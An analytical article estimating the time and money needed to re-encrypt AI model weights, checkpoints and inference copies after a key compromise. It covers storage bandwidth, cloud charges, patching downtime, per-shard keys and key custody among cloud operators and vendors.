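A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) fills 2 TB when each parameter is stored at 2 bytes. A checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, which is a set of running values for each parameter that the training algorithm needs to resume. If a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter in total, it fills 14 TB, and 500 checkpoints fill 7,000 TB, or 7 petabytes (PB).

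The 14 bytes are an assumption in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025), a study of more than 85,000 checkpoints by the storage company VAST Data. This assumption makes the study's estimates of model size uncertain by about 15%. MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks, gives a checkpoint size of 15 TB for a trillion-parameter model, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. Micron, which makes memory and drives, puts the largest MLPerf checkpoint at 18 TB. Storing 500 checkpoints would take 7.5 PB at 15 TB each, or 9 PB at 18 TB each.

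The number 500 is also an assumption. Lockwood's checkpoints came from 40 training runs, an average of about 2,100 per run, but that average counts the checkpoints written to shared storage, not the ones developers kept. A developer who kept all 2,100 would have about 30 PB of checkpoints for a model of this size.

More copies may exist on the training servers. Lockwood infers that developers save checkpoints frequently to each server's disks and copy them to shared storage less often. In one run of an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes. An inventory that covered only shared storage would miss the local copies, which the old key still decrypts.

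### Reading and writing the archive

Re-encryption reads every byte once and writes it once. If reading and writing share a bandwidth *B*, an archive of size *D* takes:

time = 2*D* / *B*

At an assumed 100 GB/s, re-keying the weights takes 40 seconds, one checkpoint takes 280 seconds, and all 500 checkpoints take about 39 hours. Reading the new files back to verify them, as in the hospitals' procedure, raises the total to 58 hours.

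The time grows in proportion to the model. The next table uses the checkpoint sizes from MLCommons and leaves out verification.

| Parameters | One checkpoint | 500 checkpoints | Time at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 105 GB | 53 TB | 18 minutes |
| 70 billion | 912 GB | 456 TB | 2.5 hours |
| 405 billion | 5.29 TB | 2.6 PB | 15 hours |
| 1 trillion | 15 TB | 7.5 PB | 42 hours |

Many storage systems are faster than 100 GB/s. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports September 2026 benchmark results in which an Everpure system wrote checkpoints at 942 GB/s and read them at 632 GB/s. Microsoft's Azure Managed Lustre, a cloud file service, wrote at 690 GB/s. NVIDIA's AIStore, object storage of the kind cloud customers often use for archives, reached 143 GB/s. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* gives 400 to 600 GB/s on a 100-petabyte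 file system for Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

| Storage | Speed | Time to re-encrypt 7 PB | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage in 40 production runs | 50 to 200 GB/s | 19 to 78 hours | Lockwood |
| NVIDIA AIStore | 143 GB/s writing, with the same speed assumed for reading | 27 hours | StorageReview |
| Aurora, Lustre file system | 400 to 600 GB/s | 6 to 10 hours | ALCF |
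| Azure Managed Lustre | 690 GB/s writing, 407 GB/s reading in a different test | 8 hours | StorageReview |
| Everpure FlashBlade//EXA | 942 GB/s writing, 632 GB/s reading | 5 hours | StorageReview |

The shortest times are too optimistic for an archive. Everpure's test system had about 866 TB of usable space, an eighth of what the 500 checkpoints need, and the Azure system, at 4.5 PB, was also too small. Developers also have good reason to keep old checkpoints on cheaper, slower storage, so one to three days is a more realistic estimate than five hours.

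Processor time is a much smaller problem. At an assumed 5 GB/s per core, decrypting and encrypting 7 PB takes about 778 core-hours. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured 13.9 GB/s on one core with AES-256-GCM, an authenticated form of AES, which reduces the time to 280 core-hours. Biggers (2025), a developer of Linux's encryption code, reported 35.2 GB/s on a recent AMD server processor in a discussion of AES-128-XTS, a mode for encrypting disks. At that speed, the job would take 110 core-hours, but XTS doesn't detect altered data, so the AES-256-GCM figure is the better guide for checkpoints. Eight cores at 13.9 GB/s can keep up with storage that moves 100 GB/s.

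Training can continue while the developer re-encrypts the archive. In almost all of Lockwood's 40 runs, copying checkpoints to shared storage took up less than 10% of the time. If re-encryption used a 100 GB/s system for the other 90%, it would finish in about 43 hours. The developer would have to slow re-encryption down if the run also read its training data from that storage.

### Cloud charges and spare space

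AWS bills re-wrapping a file as one ordinary write request, whatever the file's size. At an assumed $0.005 per 1,000 requests, re-wrapping an archive of 7 million 1 GB files costs $35. AWS can do this without retrieving files from its slow archive tiers.

A developer who relies on TEEs may not be able to use re-wrapping at all. It changes only encryption that AWS manages, so it doesn't affect encryption the developer added before uploading. It also doesn't work on files that AWS encrypts with a key supplied by the customer. Even where re-wrapping is possible, it leaves the stolen data key in use.

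Writing 7 million new files costs about another $35 in requests, but the developer also has to store both versions until the new ones pass verification. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, a second copy of 7 PB costs $140,000 a month. Converting a tenth of the archive at a time reduces the extra storage to 700 TB, or $14,000 a month.

The program should run in the same cloud region as the data. At an assumed $50 per terabyte for data leaving the provider's network, downloading the archive to convert it elsewhere would cost $350,000.

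### Copies on inference servers

Inference servers, which run the finished model, need their own copies of the weights. If 500 servers store 2 TB each, these copies add 1 PB. The developer could encrypt the weights once under a new key and send them to every server, which would take about 2.8 hours from storage that delivers 100 GB/s.

Each server could instead re-encrypt its own copy. At an assumed disk speed of 5 GB/s, this takes 13 minutes, and all the servers can do it at once. Sending a new copy is safer if the attack let someone alter files, because the server's existing copy may have been changed.

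After a restart, each server must also load the weights into its GPUs through an encrypted connection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured almost 10 GB/s on this connection and found that adding processor cores doesn't speed it up, because each GPU's secure session runs on a single core. Eight GPUs, each loading an eighth of the weights, would take about 25 seconds if their connections didn't slow one another down.

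The size of each transfer can matter more than the speed of the encryption. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per transfer on Blackwell GPUs. Loading 2 TB in 1 MB pieces, one after another, would add 11 minutes. With 1 GB pieces, the delay would be less than a second.

### Stopping the training run

Updating firmware is expensive because it leaves GPUs idle. Suppose a training run uses 16,000 GPUs, each GPU-hour costs $3, and the whole run stops for six hours while engineers install the fix, restart the servers, attest them again and reload a checkpoint. All these figures are assumptions:

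16,000 × 6 × $3 = $288,000

A run on 100,000 GPUs would lose $1.8 million in the same time. Little of the delay comes from reloading the 14 TB checkpoint, which takes 140 seconds to read at 100 GB/s. If the fix can load while the servers run, as some of Intel's fixes can, the operator avoids most of the cost.

A planned stop loses no training progress, because the developer can save a checkpoint just before it. An emergency stop loses the work done since the last checkpoint. MLCommons calculates that a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes is appropriate for a cluster of 16,000 GPUs, so the lost work would be worth at most about $7,400. With a checkpoint every 40 minutes, the loss could reach $32,000.

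Patching in batches is harder for training than for inference. Inference servers mostly work independently, so a developer can patch 50 at a time while the others answer requests. In most large training runs, every server must finish a step before any can start the next, so removing a few stops them all. The developer needs spare servers to replace the ones removed.

With 1,000 patched spare GPUs, engineers could replace 1,000 unpatched ones in the run, patch those for six hours, and repeat. The run would need 16 swaps, each with a restart, and the last unpatched GPUs would be removed after 96 hours. The 16 restarts would cost less than a single six-hour stop if each took under 22.5 minutes. At ten minutes each, they would cost $128,000, which is $160,000 less than the stop.

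That saving depends on the spares being otherwise idle. If they would have been running experiments, using them for 96 hours costs 1,000 × 96 × $3 = $288,000, the same as the complete stop.

The restarts can add almost no downtime if engineers make the swaps when a fault has already stopped the run. MLCommons reports that Meta's cluster of 16,000 GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days while training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. If engineers swapped one batch at every second failure, they would have about six hours for each batch and finish in about four days.

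Batches delay the new key by those four days, because vulnerable servers are still in the group. Stopping the run makes sense if anyone has seen the attack in use or it works remotely. Batches are more reasonable if only a server administrator can mount the attack and the developer employs all the administrators. Neither method helps against a physical attack that has no fix.

### The total

The next table adds the main costs for the trillion-parameter model. Every price and quantity in it is an assumption. Each inference server has eight GPUs.

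| Cost | Calculation | Amount | Needed if only new data gets a new key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle training GPUs | 16,000 GPUs × 6 hours × $3 | $288,000 | Yes |
| Idle inference GPUs | 4,000 GPUs × 6 hours × $3 | $72,000 | Yes |
| Spare storage | 7,000 TB × $20 for one month | $140,000 | No |
| Engineers' time for re-encryption | 800 hours × $200 | $160,000 | No |
| Processor time | 778 core-hours × $0.05 | $39 | No |

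Full re-keying adds about $300,000 to the $360,000 the developer has to spend on patching anyway, for a total of about $660,000. Faster storage and AES barely change the added cost. Converting the archive a tenth at a time would save up to $126,000. If the archive is badly organised, staff time could cost far more, because engineers would have to find every copy before deleting the old versions.

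### What the money buys

Re-keying doesn't stop a thief who has read 2 TB of weights from a server's memory, because the thief can use them without a key. Training a new model doesn't make the old one secret again, but it can make the stolen one obsolete.

The cost of training gives a rough idea of what the thief has gained. At $3 per GPU-hour, running 16,000 GPUs for 54 days costs about $62 million. A larger run, with an assumed 100,000 GPUs for 90 days, costs $648 million. These are estimates, not published budgets, and they exclude staff, data and failed experiments. The developer could lose less than this because it still has the model, or more because it may lose its lead over competitors.

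The $300,000 cost of re-encryption is small compared with these sums. It would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $62 million loss by 0.5 percentage points. However, re-encryption helps only if the thief has the key, doesn't yet have the weights, and would later have obtained an encrypted copy. Many thefts don't meet these conditions. For example, an attack that reads an inference server's memory can take the key and the weights together. Re-encrypting the copies on the other 499 servers would then protect nothing, because they contain the same weights.

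An attacker is more likely to have a key without the weights after forging an attestation. The key-management service would send the key to the fake server, but the attacker would still have to get the encrypted files separately. This is also likely in a data centre that limits how fast data can leave. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for developers who want to withstand attacks by the most capable states, proposes a hardware-enforced limit of this kind around the systems that handle a developer's most sensitive weights. The draft leaves the exact limit open.

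A thief could copy a 32-byte key almost at once under any such limit. At an assumed 1 MB/s, copying 2 TB of weights would take 23 days, and copying a full checkpoint would take 162 days. If the developer re-encrypted everything and deleted the old copies within 39 hours, the thief could have copied at most 140 GB, or 7% of the weights. Full re-keying would be well worth the money in this case.

The limit doesn't protect copies that leave the building by other means. Thiergart and colleagues recommend that developers move larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media. A drive lost in transit stays encrypted under its old key permanently, so the developer should know where every drive is before assuming that re-encryption has worked.

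New data costs the least to protect. A training run has to write its future checkpoints anyway, so encrypting them under a new key adds almost nothing to storage costs. If a thief takes the weights on day 30 of a 90-day run and the developer then shuts the thief out, the new key protects the results of the remaining 60 days, which cost $432 million on the larger run.

Most of the value of old data is in a few files. Re-encrypting the finished weights and the newest full checkpoint takes 320 seconds in total at 100 GB/s. The other 499 checkpoints take nearly all of the 39 hours, and most of them are earlier, weaker versions of the same model. If those 499 checkpoints were worth $1 million in total, spending $300,000 on them would make sense only if it reduced the chance of losing them by at least 30 percentage points.

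Many old checkpoints are better deleted than re-encrypted, because deleting them outright protects them equally well and avoids rewriting the data. A developer that kept 20 of its 500 checkpoints would have 280 TB to re-encrypt, which would take 93 minutes at 100 GB/s and need spare storage costing $5,600 for a month. Researchers who want to study how the model developed could keep more checkpoints by dropping the optimizer state, which reduces each one from 14 TB to 2 TB.

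Some old checkpoints need as much protection as the newest ones. A checkpoint saved before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests might be more useful to a thief than the released version. Others may be evidence that an auditor or court needs. When deciding which checkpoints to keep, the developer should consider how useful each one is to the developer and to a thief, as well as its age.

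### Separate keys for checkpoints and shards

A developer can reduce the work of a future re-keying by giving each checkpoint its own random data key. Training servers write a checkpoint in many pieces, called shards, and each shard can have its own key. In the MLCommons benchmark, 1,024 processes save a trillion-parameter checkpoint. With one shard per process, 500 checkpoints would need 512,000 keys, which would take up only about 16 MB.

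Suppose a compromised server with eight GPUs took part in saving and loading 30 of the 500 checkpoints. Each of its GPUs handled one shard per checkpoint, and the key manager logged every key it released. The amount to re-encrypt depends on how the developer assigned the keys:

| Keys | Data the server's keys can open | Time to re-encrypt at 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole archive | 500 × 14 TB = 7 PB | 39 hours |
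| One per checkpoint | 30 × 14 TB = 420 TB | 2.3 hours |
| One per shard | 30 × 14 TB × 8/1,024 = 3.3 TB | 66 seconds |

If each shard had its own key, a thief who took all the keys on one training server could open less than 1% of any checkpoint. The thief might still see more of the model during training, because some training methods send every server the full weights, one layer at a time. An inference server that runs the whole model needs every shard, so separate keys don't limit what it can leak.

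The saving also depends on knowing which servers an attacker reached. If a flaw affects every processor in the cluster and anyone with remote access could have used it, the developer has to treat all 512,000 keys as stolen and re-encrypt whatever it wants to keep. Separate keys help more when the attacker needed physical access to a particular server or control of its operating system, since the developer can then compare the key manager's log with its records of who had access.

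Separate keys also make deletion more reliable. If a checkpoint's key hasn't leaked, the developer can destroy every copy of the key and make all encrypted copies of that checkpoint unreadable, including those on forgotten disks. If one key encrypted the whole archive, destroying it would also make the checkpoints the developer wanted to keep unreadable.

### Who controls the keys

A developer that rents its servers has to coordinate a re-keying with other companies. An Anthropic paper on running models in TEEs treats the model's owner as one of three parties to each computation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work further. The platform operator installs firmware and responds to incidents, but may not have the model keys or unencrypted weights. The confidential-computing software supplier is responsible for patches and for enforcing key-release rules, and may hold production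 keys only if it also runs a trusted key-release service.

This separation is sensible, but it means no company can complete the response alone. The operator can patch a server while the key-management service still accepts the old firmware, or the service can start rejecting servers before the operator has had time to patch them. NVIDIA wants the system to fail closed, so rejecting servers too early would take the model offline. The companies should agree in advance who changes the attestation policy and how long servers have to comply.

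In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected weights or their keys, including at least one specially vetted custodian for operations on the weights. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to use an emergency re-keying as cover for copying the archive. It could also delay an urgent response, which is a risk organisations should consider under the US government security catalogue on which the draft builds. With 512,000 shard keys, the two people would have to approve the program and the list of files once, rather than each key.

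Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the security levels that the draft is based on in a 2024 report for RAND, a research institute. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* covers how trusted execution environments (TEEs) protect against a compromised operating system, but a developer should also budget for flaws in the hardware.

Better accelerators could reduce how much a developer has to re-key after a processor flaw. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, each AI accelerator keeps its keys in a separate secure component and decrypts the weights itself, so the server's CPU never has the keys or the decrypted weights. A CPU flaw like those behind WireTap would then expose much less. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the CPU's TEE for isolating memory and checking code. The proposed design also gives each accelerator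 an identity key that is set during manufacturing and can't be changed. If someone extracted that key, the developer would have to stop trusting the accelerator.
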